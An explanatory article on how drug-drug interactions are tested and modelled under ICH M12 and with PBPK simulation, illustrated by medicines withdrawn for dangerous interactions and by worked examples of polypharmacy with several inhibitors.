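A negative result covers even more combinations. If a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor does not change exposure to the new drug, ICH says developers can generally assume that other strong, moderate and weak inhibitors will not either. One study of perhaps 16 people can then replace separate tests of dozens of drug pairs. But a negative result can mean that the laboratory work identified the wrong enzyme, in which case developers should investigate how the body actually clears the drug.

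This reasoning holds as long as the drugs share a mechanism and have no other relevant effects. An inhibitor's class describes its effect on a sensitive index drug, and drugs that rely less on the enzyme are affected less. Many inhibitors also block transporters, so a drug that depends on both the enzyme and a blocked transporter may be affected more than the inhibitor's class suggests.

Developers have several ways to reduce the number of studies further:

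- In a "cocktail" study, volunteers take several index drugs at once, each dependent on a different enzyme or transporter. Ideally the index drugs do not interact with one another.
- Some people inherit a version of CYP2D6 or CYP2C19 that does not work. Comparing their exposure with other people's can replace a study with a strong inhibitor.
- If a drug reversibly inhibits several liver enzymes in the laboratory, a clinical study of the one it inhibits most strongly can clear the others when it finds no effect.
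- Researchers can track a natural substance that a transporter removes from the blood. If coproporphyrin I rises less than 1.25-fold after a dose of the new drug, the drug is unlikely to block the liver transporters OATP1B1 and OATP1B3.

Developers also test some specific pairs, choosing drugs that the intended patients are likely to take. For example, they might study a new diabetes drug with a common statin. ICH advises developers to consider interactions with hormonal contraceptives when a drug could harm a fetus and women who might become pregnant will use it. Doctors get more precise advice from these studies than from index studies, but the results are harder to apply to other drugs.

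Regulators then have to decide which changes in exposure matter. Developers sometimes propose that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio should lie between 80% and 125%. ICH accepts this default but considers it too strict for most drugs, and prefers limits based on how each drug's benefits and harms vary with exposure. If an interaction exceeds the limits, the label may tell doctors to change a dose, separate the doses in time, monitor the patient, use another drug or avoid the combination. In the presentation *ICH M12 Drug Interaction Final Guidance Clinical DDI Assessments*, FDA official Reynolds (2024) adds the practical test of whether doctors and patients can reasonably follow the instructions.

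### Simulating combinations that nobody has tested

Developers increasingly use physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) models to extend clinical results. These computer simulations represent the body as a set of organs with realistic sizes, blood flows and enzyme levels. Modellers vary these values to create virtual people.

A developer might first run a clinical study with a strong inhibitor, adjust the model until it reproduces the result, and then simulate the effects of weaker inhibitors instead of testing them in people. Models can also replace some clinical studies in an application for approval, as *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling and Simulations in Lieu of Clinical Pharmacology Studies* describes for the leukaemia drug asciminib.

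In July 2025, European regulators accepted version 19 of Simcyp, a commercial PBPK platform, for predicting average inhibition of six CYP enzymes or enzyme groups. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025) lets developers who meet its conditions cite the platform's established accuracy. A workshop report by the agency describes Simcyp as the only platform qualified this way so far. For other platforms, regulators still judge the evidence case by case or consider validation work published by groups of companies.

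The assessment compared Simcyp's predictions with clinical results. An earlier round of the comparison gave these figures for the exposure ratio:

| Type of inhibition | Studies | Prediction within 1.25-fold | Within 1.5-fold | Within 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 187 | 73% | 93% | 98% |
| Inactivation | 68 | 69% | 79% | 97% |

The twofold standard is common in this field, but it is lenient for small interactions. If the true ratio is 1.5, any prediction from 0.75 to 3 passes, including a prediction that exposure will fall. The percentages also give a study of six people the same weight as a study of sixty.

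The agency's assessors therefore asked for a statistical analysis that accounted for each study's size and uncertainty. Across 220 studies, Simcyp overestimated the exposure ratio by about 6% for reversible inhibition and 4% for inactivation. The remaining error was about 18% and 25%, respectively. So when Simcyp predicts a doubling of exposure, the true average ratio is probably between 1.4 and 2.5 for reversible inhibition, and between 1.3 and 2.9 for inactivation. That's accurate enough for many dosing decisions, but not for a drug with a very narrow safety margin.

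These results come from conditions that favour the model. They apply only when a developer has already run a clinical study with a strong inhibitor or a sensitive object drug and used it to check the model. The comparison also drew on studies that had found exposure increases of more than 20%, so it provides little evidence of how often Simcyp would predict an interaction where none exists.

Simcyp was less reliable at predicting differences between people. It underestimated the spread in individual exposure ratios about twofold, although that estimate is very uncertain (credible interval 0.53 to 7.5). Patients at the far end of the spread are most likely to be harmed. If exposure doubled on average and individual ratios varied by about 30%, about one person in twenty would have a ratio above 3.3. A model that predicted half the true spread would put that threshold at about 2.6. The European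 Medicines Agency excluded individual variation from the qualification, as well as transporters, induction, enzymes other than CYPs and people who are not white. Regulators can still consider models for these purposes, but developers have to justify them separately.

There is less evidence on transporters. *Coproporphyrin I PBPK model in the open systems pharmacology suite enables precise* reports a model of drugs that block OATP1B1 and OATP1B3. The model predicted 27 of 30 exposure ratios within twofold, and 83% met a stricter standard that allows less error for small interactions. These results are encouraging, but the model covers only a few drugs.

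Models can also predict exposure to a drug well but be less accurate for one of its breakdown products. *Development of an adult whole-body PBPK model of irinotecan and its metabolites* describes a model whose predicted exposure ratios for the cancer drug irinotecan and its active form, SN-38, were all within twofold of the clinical results. But when patients also took the CYP3A4 inhibitor ketoconazole, exposure to another breakdown product fell to 3% of the comparison level, while the model predicted 11%. Part of the fall was due to dose, because the comparison patients received three and a half times as much irinotecan.

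### What the tests leave out

M12 does not cover pharmacodynamic interactions, such as the one between opioids and benzodiazepines. Doctors know this combination is dangerous because they understand what both kinds of drug do. For a drug with a new mechanism of action, that knowledge may not exist yet. The guideline also excludes the effects of food, stomach acid and binding in the gut, though regional guidelines cover some of these.

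The index-drug method does not apply to every interaction M12 covers. Pharmacologists have not found suitable index drugs for transporters or for certain enzymes, such as CYP2B6, mainly because the candidates affect too many other routes. In these cases, developers choose a drug that patients are likely to take, and the result may hold only for that pair of drugs.

ICH states that clinical testing of all possible combinations "is not feasible". Most interaction studies involve two drugs and consider one enzyme or transporter at a time. The guideline lists several "complex scenarios" that do not fit this design:

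- One or more drugs block both an enzyme and a transporter.
- One or more drugs block several transporters.
- Some of a drug's breakdown routes are blocked while others are induced, or the same route is affected both ways.
- Inhibitors block more than one of the enzymes that break down a drug.
- A patient was born without one working enzyme, and an inhibitor blocks the drug's other route.
- A patient taking an inhibitor also has poor liver or kidney function.
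- Two drugs each change the other's level.

Several of these situations are ordinary for an older patient on many medicines, and they can cause trouble. For example, if two enzymes each handle 24% of a drug's removal, neither reaches the 25% threshold. Blocking one raises exposure by about a third, but blocking both nearly doubles it.

ICH recommends that developers consider such combinations by putting together what they know from separate studies, often with a model. This may be the only practical approach, but the model's parts also need checking. *Evaluation of Complex Drug Interactions Between Elexacaftor-Tezacaftor-Ivacaftor and Statins Using Physiologically Based* describes a simulation of a three-drug cystic fibrosis treatment taken with statins. The researchers checked the model's CYP enzyme predictions against clinical studies, but they could not check its transporter predictions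 because nobody had run the necessary studies.

### What large trials can add

Phase 3 trials could in principle reveal harms that the interaction tests miss, since some participants take other medicines. Developers can plan a nested study, which measures drug levels in trial participants who take a particular second drug. Such a study has the advantage of involving real patients, but it depends on enough of them taking the second drug and on accurate records of when they took each drug.

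If 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and 2% of them also take drug B, 60 people take both, several times as many as in a typical interaction study. Their blood samples would probably show it if B doubled exposure to the new drug.

Rare injuries are different. If the pair seriously harms 1 in 1,000 people who take it, the chance that at least one of the 60 is harmed is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one case, the developer would need about 3,000 users of the pair, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With 2% of participants taking drug B, this would require a trial programme of about 150,000 people.

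One case would seldom be enough to identify the cause. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, a trial would need about 6,300 users of the pair among 315,000 participants. If, as a precaution, the developer had excluded people taking drug B, even the largest trial would include no users of the pair.

If a million people took the new drug after approval and 2% of them also took drug B, the pair would seriously harm about 20 people.

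## Medicines whose dangerous interactions came to light after approval

Between 1993 and 2001, companies took five medicines off general sale, largely because of dangerous interactions with other drugs. The five were an allergy tablet, a shingles treatment, a blood pressure drug, a heartburn drug and a statin. Nobody seems to have foreseen some of these interactions, but others had been predicted, or were described in the drug's instructions, before the first patients died.

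The number of people harmed is uncertain for most of the five medicines. *A dirty dozen*, a list of withdrawn drugs by the US public television programme Frontline, gives some of the reasons. Reporting is voluntary, a doctor and a patient may both report the same case, and many reports contain too little information to judge.

### Terfenadine with ketoconazole

The FDA approved terfenadine (Seldane) in May 1985 as an antihistamine that did not cause drowsiness. The enzyme CYP3A4 normally converts almost all of each dose into a product that relieves allergies and has little effect on the heart, so trials of terfenadine alone revealed little about the unconverted drug's effects.

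Terfenadine itself slows the heart's electrical recovery. After each beat, heart muscle cells restore their charge by letting potassium flow out through a channel that terfenadine blocks. The delay appears on an electrocardiogram (ECG) as a longer QT interval. If the interval becomes long enough, a stray beat can start torsades de pointes, a very fast rhythm in which the heart pumps little blood. Patients may faint, and some die. The antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that converts terfenadine into another compound, so terfenadine reaches the heart unchanged.

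FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* summarises a case, published by doctors in 1990, of a 39-year-old woman who had been fainting on and off for two days. She was taking terfenadine at the normal dose and an antibiotic, and had started ketoconazole on her own for a yeast infection. Her QT interval, corrected for heart rate, was 655 milliseconds; anything above about 460 is long for a woman. The toxicology blog EMCrit adds that the fainting began about two days after she started the ketoconazole, and that the antibiotic had probably caused the yeast infection.

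A single case rarely proves that a combination is dangerous, but an experiment soon supported this case. Six healthy volunteers took terfenadine for a week and then added ketoconazole (NEJM Clinician, 1993). All six developed measurable levels of unconverted terfenadine and a longer QT interval, and four had to stop ketoconazole within a week because of changes on their ECGs. Because the interaction affected all six, a study this small could probably have found it before 1985, if someone had thought to run one.

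In 1992 terfenadine's label gained a prominent warning. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, the warning covered use with ketoconazole or the antibiotic erythromycin, use in people with serious liver disease, and overdoses, including single doses as low as 360 mg, six times the normal dose. Erythromycin was one of the most widely prescribed antibiotics in the United States, and doctors often used it for infections of the nose, throat and chest, so people with allergies were quite likely to receive both drugs.

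GAO's *Drugs Withdrawn From Market*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, dates terfenadine's withdrawal to February 1998, nearly 13 years after approval and more than seven years after the published case. By then the manufacturer was selling terfenadine's breakdown product as a separate drug, fexofenadine, so patients had an alternative that worked the same way without the danger to the heart.

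### Sorivudine with fluorouracil drugs

Japan approved sorivudine for shingles in 1993, and Nippon Shoji launched it that September as Usevir. According to The Pharma Letter's *Nippon Shoji On 105-Day Suspension* (1994), the company had failed to tell the health ministry about patients who died during the trials. The company reportedly said it had not believed sorivudine was the direct cause of the deaths.

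Gut bacteria convert some sorivudine into BVU, which permanently disables DPD, the main enzyme that breaks down the cancer drug fluorouracil. Laboratory measurements suggest that five days of sorivudine would raise a patient's exposure to fluorouracil about fivefold. Fluorouracil attacks dividing cells, so an excess destroys bone marrow and the lining of the gut. Rats given sorivudine with tegafur, which the body converts into fluorouracil, developed bloody diarrhoea, lost white blood cells and died within ten days.

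Shingles is common in people with cancer, because the disease and its treatment weaken the immune system. Many people prescribed sorivudine for it were therefore also taking fluorouracil or a drug that turns into it. *Questionnaires Relating to the Transmission of Drug Information* (Hamada, Koide and colleagues, 1994) reports 15 deaths from the interaction between September and November 1993. Another count gives 18, possibly because it includes deaths in trials. Patients who took sorivudine alone, or with other kinds of cancer drug, did not suffer this poisoning.

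The manufacturer withdrew the drug within about a month of launch, faster than in the other four cases, because so many people died in so short a time. But The Pharma Letter reports that Nippon Shoji and its partner Eisai received information about deaths on 20 September, 22 days before the public announcement.

Sorivudine's package insert carried an instruction to avoid combining it with fluorouracil-type drugs. Hamada and colleagues surveyed 270 doctors who had opportunities to prescribe fluorouracil-type drugs in trials. At the time of the survey, 88% knew about the interaction. Newspapers were the largest source, at 48.5%, and only 2.5% had learned of it from the insert. The doctors also reported on their handling of about 610 individual patients. In 48% of these cases, they had not checked at all whether the patient was taking sorivudine.

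Hamada and colleagues also list the issue of telling patients they have cancer as one of the causes. Japanese doctors at that time often withheld the diagnosis, and a patient who did not know what the cancer tablets were for could hardly mention them to the doctor treating the shingles.

### Mibefradil with many common drugs

Switzerland approved mibefradil (Posicor) for high blood pressure and angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) in 1996, and the United States followed in June 1997. Patients in trials generally tolerated it well, and it stayed in the body long enough to be taken once a day, which is convenient for long-term treatment.

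Mibefradil inactivates CYP3A4 and also blocks CYP2D6, CYP1A2 and the transporter P-glycoprotein. A single 100 mg dose raised volunteers' exposure to midazolam eight- to ninefold, above the fivefold rise that now defines a strong inhibitor. Mibefradil also slowed the heart, which made it dangerous with other drugs that do the same, even when their levels did not change.

Soon after mibefradil's launch, doctors reported serious interactions with drugs that heart patients often take. *Drug-drug interactions of new active substances* (Kondo-Oestreicher, Dayer and colleagues, 1999) describes how the interactions continued after the companies and regulators changed the prescribing information. Then a trial in patients with heart failure showed a trend towards more deaths among those on mibefradil. The researchers think interactions with several other drugs may explain this, although a trend in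 one trial is not conclusive. Mibefradil came off the US market in June 1998, just under a year after approval. GAO lists harmful interactions between mibefradil and 26 other drugs.

Kondo-Oestreicher and colleagues concluded that several of the interactions were predictable from data available before launch, and that people had in fact predicted them. The predictions included a theoretical risk of severe toxicity in some patients. Their first lesson is that anyone reading an interaction study should look at the most extreme effects possible in an individual, as well as the average. They also concluded that a drug with a high potential for interactions can be very risky even when its warnings are adequate.

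A long-term drug with many interactions gives doctors many chances to make a mistake. As a made-up example, suppose a patient on mibefradil would otherwise receive one of the 26 drugs twice a year, and a doctor or pharmacist catches the problem nine times out of ten. The chance that at least one dangerous prescription gets through is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, in the first year and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, over five years.

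### Cisapride and a warning that changed little

The FDA approved cisapride (Propulsid) in 1993 for night-time heartburn. The drug speeds the movement of contents through the stomach and gut. Like terfenadine, it can lengthen the QT interval and depends on CYP3A4 to clear it from the body, so ketoconazole, erythromycin and clarithromycin can each raise it to dangerous levels. Existing conditions, such as heart disease or low blood potassium, also put some patients at risk.

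The harm from cisapride came to light through reports from doctors and others, which FDA staff examined to judge the probable cause of each case (Wysowski, Corken and colleagues, 2001). By the end of 1999 there were 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythm, including 80 deaths, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000). In an analysis of 270 of the reports, about 85% involved patients with an identifiable risk, such as another drug or an illness, Pharmaceutical Executive reports. The other 40 or so patients had no identifiable risk, so a warning about known risks would not have protected them even if doctors had followed it carefully.

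The FDA strengthened the warnings on cisapride's label in 1998, and the manufacturer, Janssen, wrote to doctors about the change. *Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, 2000) measured the effect on prescribing among patients at three sites in the year before the warning and the year after it. The study counted use as contraindicated if the patient had a condition, or was taking another drug, that the label ruled out.

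| Site | Contraindicated use, year before | Contraindicated use, year after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 24% |
| B | 30% | 28% |
| C, a state Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

The proportion fell by two percentage points at each site. Medicaid insures people on low incomes, many of them in poor health, which may explain why so many of its patients had a reason to avoid cisapride. The study does not show how many of these patients were injured, and records of prescriptions and diagnoses cannot show whether a doctor had weighed the risk and accepted it. But if most doctors had heeded the warning, the proportion should have fallen much further.

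Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the US consumer group Public Citizen, treats the result as evidence that label changes and letters do not protect patients. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one drug, though sorivudine's package insert had similarly failed to protect patients.

In January 2000 the FDA went further and told doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort in severe heartburn, and to perform an ECG first (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). Janssen stopped general marketing in the United States that July, seven years after approval, but kept the drug available to a few patients whom nothing else had helped. Canada's health ministry had announced a withdrawal at the end of May. In an editorial, CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, complained that Canada had again acted later than the FDA. The journal promised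 to pass on the FDA's warnings to Canadian doctors itself.

### Cerivastatin with gemfibrozil

The FDA approved cerivastatin (Baycol) in 1997 on evidence that it lowered cholesterol. Doctors often wanted to combine it with a fibrate called gemfibrozil, which lowers another type of blood fat. Both drugs can damage muscle. In severe cases, called rhabdomyolysis, muscle breaks down and releases its contents into the blood, which can cause kidney failure.

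Two enzymes, CYP3A4 and CYP2C8, break down cerivastatin, which should have offered some protection. But gemfibrozil disables CYP2C8 and blocks the liver transporter OATP1B1, so cerivastatin builds up in the blood. Gemfibrozil also adds its own effect on muscle.

Cerivastatin's link to muscle damage emerged from reports made while it was on the market. *Rhabdomyolysis with HMG-CoA reductase inhibitors and gemfibrozil combination therapy* (2004), a US government study, compared the reports for different statins. Cerivastatin had 4.24 reports per 100,000 prescriptions, while each of the other statins had far fewer than one. More than 80% of the patients were hospitalized for kidney failure and dialysis, and 80 died.

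Reports cannot give the true risk, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. In *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs*, David Graham and co-workers estimated it from the insurance records of 252,460 patients in 11 US health plans, and found 24 who had been hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis. The table shows the rates, with the combined figures from Relias Media's *Pharmacology Watch*. A person-year is one person taking the treatment for a year.

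| Treatment | Cases per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| Atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin alone | 0.44 |
| One of those three with a fibrate | 5.98 |
| Cerivastatin alone | 5.34 |
| Cerivastatin with a fibrate | 1,035 |

Cerivastatin alone caused muscle damage about 12 times as often as the other three statins. Taken with a fibrate, it put about one patient in ten in hospital for each year of treatment. The additive model gives the rate to expect if the drugs did not interact. A fibrate raised the rate for the other statins by about 5.5 cases per 10,000 person-years. Adding the same amount to the rate for cerivastatin alone gives about 11 cases per 10,000 person-years, but the actual rate was nearly 100 times that.

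The estimate for the combination is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 389 to 2,117, as expected from six cases in 58 person-years. Even the lower limit is about 35 times the additive prediction, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001, about four years after approval. Doctors had known since around 1990 that gemfibrozil could cause rhabdomyolysis when patients took it with lovastatin, an older statin, but they had less reason to expect that cerivastatin would be so much worse. Bayer made gemfibrozil a contraindication in late 1999, but some patients continued to take the two drugs together. Three years after the withdrawal, people still disagreed about whether Bayer should have acted sooner. Relias Media's *Statins, Rhabdomyolysis, and the FDA* notes that the medical journal JAMA published articles on both sides.

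### Unforeseen and unheeded interactions

It is tempting to say that these interactions were invisible before approval. That is true of one or two of them at most.

| Medicine | What people knew when it went on sale | Time on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Terfenadine | Apparently nothing about the interaction | nearly 13 years |
| Sorivudine | The insert advised against the combination, and trial patients had died | about a month |
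| Mibefradil | Existing data predicted several interactions | just under a year in the US |
| Cisapride | Ketoconazole had proved dangerous with terfenadine | 7 years |
| Cerivastatin | Gemfibrozil had caused rhabdomyolysis with lovastatin | about 4 years |

Terfenadine is the strongest example of a drug whose interaction was unknown when it was approved. But according to EMCrit, a poison information service had noticed the drug's effect on the heart in overdoses before 1990 and had not yet published it. That observation would have been a useful clue, because blocking a drug's breakdown can produce the same blood levels as an overdose.

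When the FDA approved cisapride in July 1993, the terfenadine case and the volunteer study had already appeared. Regulators knew that blocking CYP3A4 could make an apparently safe drug disturb the heart, but they probably did not know that cisapride was such a drug. Ignorance was no longer the main problem after the 1998 warning, when 24% to 58% of cisapride users, depending on the site, were still taking the drug against the label's advice.

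People knew that mibefradil and cerivastatin each interacted with other medicines, but they underestimated how large the effect would be in some patients. They also overestimated how well a warning about mibefradil would work.

Sorivudine is the clearest case of a known danger that people did not act on. The Pharma Letter reports that a company manual, written before launch, described side effects that could "lead to death in the worst cases". This contradicts the company's statement that it had not considered the combination potentially fatal. The Pharma Letter also reports that the chairman of the council that advised Japan's regulator expressed regret that its members "could not foresee" the side effects. He may well have been sincere, since the company had not reported the trial deaths, and the company, the regulator and the doctors each had different information.

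Hindsight makes all these interactions look more obvious than they were. As Kontsioti and colleagues point out, pharmacologists can predict far more interactions than ever harm patients. A developer looking at a new drug in 1996 would therefore have seen many possible dangers, most of which would never have harmed anyone. That excuse is weaker when the predicted effect is large and the same patients commonly take the other drug, as with sorivudine and mibefradil.

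### Did regulators approve these drugs too quickly?

Five drugs, including terfenadine and mibefradil, left the US market between September 1997 and June 1998. The FDA had recently begun reviewing applications much faster, partly using fees that companies paid under a 1992 law. Critics suspected that it was missing dangers as a result.

Friedman, Woodcock and colleagues (1999), who were senior FDA officials, defended the agency in *The safety of newly approved medicines*. They grouped the withdrawn drugs by year of approval instead of year of withdrawal. If faster reviews were letting more dangerous drugs through, more of the recently approved drugs should have been withdrawn than of those approved earlier. The officials found no such increase and concluded that the FDA's reviews and its surveillance after approval were adequate, though both would have to keep adapting.

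Grouping drugs by approval year is the right method, because drugs approved in different periods can leave the market at the same time by coincidence. The FDA had approved two of the five long before the faster reviews, one in 1973 and terfenadine in 1985. But the method needs time to work, since dangerous drugs can stay on sale for years. The list in FDA Consumer (2002), the agency's own magazine, shows that three more drugs approved in 1997, including cerivastatin, had left the market by the end of 2001. With mibefradil and the painkiller bromfenac, that makes five from a single year. The FDA approved unusually many drugs in the mid-1990s, which would account for some of these withdrawals, and the numbers are too small to prove that faster reviews were to blame.

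Sasich and Lurie (1999), two researchers at Public Citizen, replied to the officials in *Letter in JAMA Responding to Article on the Safety of Withdrawn Drugs*, arguing that the FDA had approved the drugs despite seeing serious warning signs. At a public meeting before mibefradil's approval, an FDA advisory committee had seen data suggesting that more heart failure patients died on mibefradil than on placebo, and several members voted against approval. An FDA reviewer had asked for bromfenac to carry a prominent warning about liver damage but did not get it.

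They also argued that these drugs were not needed. Mibefradil was the ninth drug of its type in the United States, and bromfenac was the twentieth of its type. Kondo-Oestreicher and colleagues had similarly written that mibefradil's interactions could be an acceptable risk, depending on its benefits. With eight established alternatives, mibefradil would have had to offer considerable extra benefit, and nobody had shown that it did.

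Friedman and colleagues mostly addressed whether faster reviews led to more withdrawals, while Sasich and Lurie mostly addressed whether the FDA gave enough weight to what it already knew. The FDA could be right about review speed and still have been wrong to approve mibefradil. The evidence from Switzerland favors Sasich and Lurie on that drug, which had gone on sale there earlier and whose interactions researchers there later concluded were predictable.

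Regulators continue to learn about serious risks after approval. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports a Yale study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them had been withdrawn, given a new warning of the most prominent kind, or named in a public safety announcement. That figure covers all kinds of harm, not only interactions, and many of the drugs remained useful. Surveillance identified these risks, but only after patients had been exposed to them.

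### Nirmatrelvir-ritonavir, approved with its interactions known

Paxlovid contains ritonavir, a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor, so it has at least as much potential for interactions as mibefradil. The FDA nevertheless authorised it for emergency use in December 2021 and fully approved it in May 2023 for adults at high risk of severe illness.

Doctors had used ritonavir, one of the drugs in Paxlovid, to treat HIV since 1996, so its interactions were unusually well documented. In the main trial of high-risk, unvaccinated people, Paxlovid cut hospital admissions and deaths by nearly 90%. The trial excluded people taking drugs that depend heavily on CYP3A4, so the label has to protect patients whom the trial did not include. Older people with several illnesses are the most likely to need Paxlovid and to take such drugs.

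The label lists drugs that patients must not combine with Paxlovid and others that need a lower dose or closer monitoring. Often the solution is simple. A patient on simvastatin can stop it during treatment and for several days afterwards, while the enzyme recovers. The transplant drug tacrolimus is more difficult, because a patient who stops it may reject the organ and one who continues at the usual dose may be poisoned. Some drugs, such as rifampicin, instead make the body clear Paxlovid too quickly. Rifampicin's effect takes weeks to fade, so stopping it on the day of diagnosis does not help.

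Treatment lasts five days, so a warning is easier to follow than it was for mibefradil. Doctors can check a patient's medicines once, at the start, instead of at every new prescription for years. They still need a complete list, and patients may get medicines from several doctors or buy some without a prescription. The woman in the 1990 terfenadine case, for example, treated herself with ketoconazole. For patients who cannot safely pause or adjust another drug, doctors can choose a different antiviral, such as remdesivir, which has far fewer interactions but must be given into a vein.

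## Three or more drugs at once

A doctor who prescribes Paxlovid usually checks it against each of the patient's other medicines in turn. Most interaction studies and label warnings also deal with two drugs at a time. But ten medicines make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and some harms may appear only when three drugs are taken together.

### Counting the combinations

A set of n drugs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 1,500 marketed drugs, that is about 1.1 million pairs and 561 million triples. Testing each triple on 16 volunteers would take about 9 billion people, more than the world's population.

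Patients take only a small fraction of these combinations. *A dataset quantifying polypharmacy in the United States* (Quinn and Shah, 2017) used the prescriptions that about 100 million insured Americans collected between 2007 and 2014 to identify all the drugs each person had in each 30-day window. Half of the people taking any prescription drug had at least two, and one in twenty had eight or more. Most possible combinations never appeared in the data, and the most common ones treated conditions that often occur together, such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

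Quinn and Shah suggest studying the common combinations first, which would help a lot of people. But they counted roughly 220 million different sets of drugs, and in about 10% of windows the patient's set appeared nowhere else in the database. Researchers can't estimate the risk of a set of drugs from one person who took it for a month.

Small surveys exaggerate how unusual patients' drug combinations are. When Quinn and Shah analysed only 100,000 people, the share of unique combinations doubled to 20%. Sutherland, Daly and colleagues (2015), in *Co-Prescription Trends in a Large Cohort of Subjects Predict Substantial Drug-Drug Interactions*, used a US survey that included just 1,523 people aged 65 and over. Among those on five or more medicines, no two took the same set.

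A woman on eight medicines may be the only person in the country taking exactly those eight, while thousands of others take the three that could harm her in combination. Researchers could learn about her risk from those other patients if they study the three drugs together.

Even pairs of drugs often go unstudied. Sutherland and colleagues searched the medical literature for 106 pairs that older people took together at least twice as often as chance would predict. They found no record that mentioned both drugs for 16 of the pairs.

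### Two tolerable inhibitors that are dangerous together

In a hypothetical patient, one liver enzyme accounts for 50% of a drug's removal, a second for 45%, and a minor route for the other 5%. The patient also takes two precipitant drugs, each of which cuts the activity of a different one of these enzymes to a tenth of normal. The exposure ratio is 1 divided by the fraction of removal capacity that remains.

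| Enzyme inhibited | Remaining removal capacity | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 1 | 1 |
| First | 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Second | 0.50 + 0.045 + 0.05 = 0.595 | 1.7 |
| Both | 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.05 = 0.145 | 6.9 |

Multiplying the two pair results predicts a 3.1-fold rise in exposure, less than half the true figure. Each inhibitor alone was tolerable because the other enzyme kept working, and neither pair study would have tested what happens when both enzymes are inhibited. On the injury curve used earlier, 1.5% of patients suffer harm at normal exposure, 7% or 8% with either inhibitor alone, and 84% with both.

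The pair results do contain enough information to predict the danger, if the person doing the calculation knows that the two enzymes work side by side. The inhibitors' effects on removal capacity then add up. If the two pair ratios are A and B, the ratio with both inhibitors is

AUCR = 1 / (1/A + 1/B − 1)

This gives the correct 6.9, but small measurement errors can ruin the prediction. If the pair studies had found ratios of 1.9 and 1.8 instead of 1.82 and 1.68, the formula would predict a 12-fold rise. Studies with 12 to 20 volunteers often can't distinguish 1.8 from 1.9.

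ICH includes this situation in its list of complex scenarios. Sutherland and colleagues found that 4% of people aged 65 and over were taking two or more inhibitors of the same CYP enzyme, rising to 30% of those on ten or more medicines. One participant took the antidepressant citalopram, which CYP2C19 breaks down, with two inhibitors of that enzyme, the antidepressant fluoxetine and the heartburn drug omeprazole. The survey did not measure drug levels, so it shows only how many people could be affected.

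### Repaglinide with two inhibitors

In 2003, Mikko Niemi and co-workers tested the combined effect of two inhibitors on repaglinide, a drug that lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. Healthy volunteers took the antifungal itraconazole, the fibrate gemfibrozil, or both, twice a day for three days, and then took a small dose of repaglinide. Kudo, Hisaka and colleagues (2012) report the results and try to explain them in *Analysis of the repaglinide concentration increase produced by gemfibrozil and itraconazole*.

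| Taken with repaglinide | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|
| Itraconazole | 1.4 |
| Gemfibrozil | 8.1 |
| Both | 19.4 |

Multiplying the results for the two drug pairs predicts an 11.3-fold increase in exposure. Itraconazole looked almost harmless on its own, but it more than doubled exposure in people already taking gemfibrozil.

Repaglinide enters liver cells through the transporter OATP1B1, and the enzymes CYP2C8 and CYP3A4 then break it down. Gemfibrozil blocks the transporter and disables CYP2C8, as it does with cerivastatin. Itraconazole blocks CYP3A4, which makes little difference while CYP2C8 is working. Once gemfibrozil has disabled CYP2C8, however, the body depends on CYP3A4 to break down repaglinide, so blocking it has a larger effect.

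The formula for two enzymes gives a removal capacity of 1/1.4 + 1/8.1 − 1, or about −0.16, which is impossible. It fails because gemfibrozil also slows repaglinide's entry into the liver, which both enzymes depend on. Slower entry multiplies the effect of inhibiting the enzymes.

A simplified calculation that includes this step can reproduce all three results. Let CYP2C8 handle 60% of the breakdown and CYP3A4 40%. Let gemfibrozil cut entry to 25% of normal and CYP2C8 activity to 16%, and let itraconazole cut CYP3A4 activity to 28%. With both drugs, the remaining capacity is

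0.25 × (0.60 × 0.16 + 0.40 × 0.28) = 0.052

so exposure rises about 19-fold. The same numbers give 1.4 for itraconazole alone and 8.1 for gemfibrozil alone. Other values would fit as well. The more detailed model that Kudo and colleagues built, which tracks concentrations over time, puts CYP2C8's share at about 80%.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that blocking several routes at once can explain the 19.4-fold rise. They adjusted their model to fit the study's results, so the close match is weaker evidence than an advance prediction would have been. However, the model also reproduced gemfibrozil's effects at other doses and times.

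Repaglinide is an imperfect example of a danger that pair studies miss, because its interaction with gemfibrozil alone was enough to rule out the combination. *A Phenotyping Tool for Seven Cytochrome P450 Enzymes and Two Transporters* describes a more recent study that found a similar 7.5-fold rise with gemfibrozil. The interaction database DDInter lists repaglinide with gemfibrozil as contraindicated, so a doctor who followed that advice would also avoid giving the two drugs with itraconazole.

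The same two inhibitors affect other drugs differently. *Itraconazole, gemfibrozil and their combination markedly raise the plasma concentrations of loperamide* (Niemi, Tornio and colleagues, 2006) found a large effect on loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine that CYP2C8 and CYP3A4 also break down. But *Coadministration of gemfibrozil and itraconazole has only a minor effect* (Niemi, Backman and colleagues, 2005) found little change in nateglinide, a diabetes drug similar to repaglinide.

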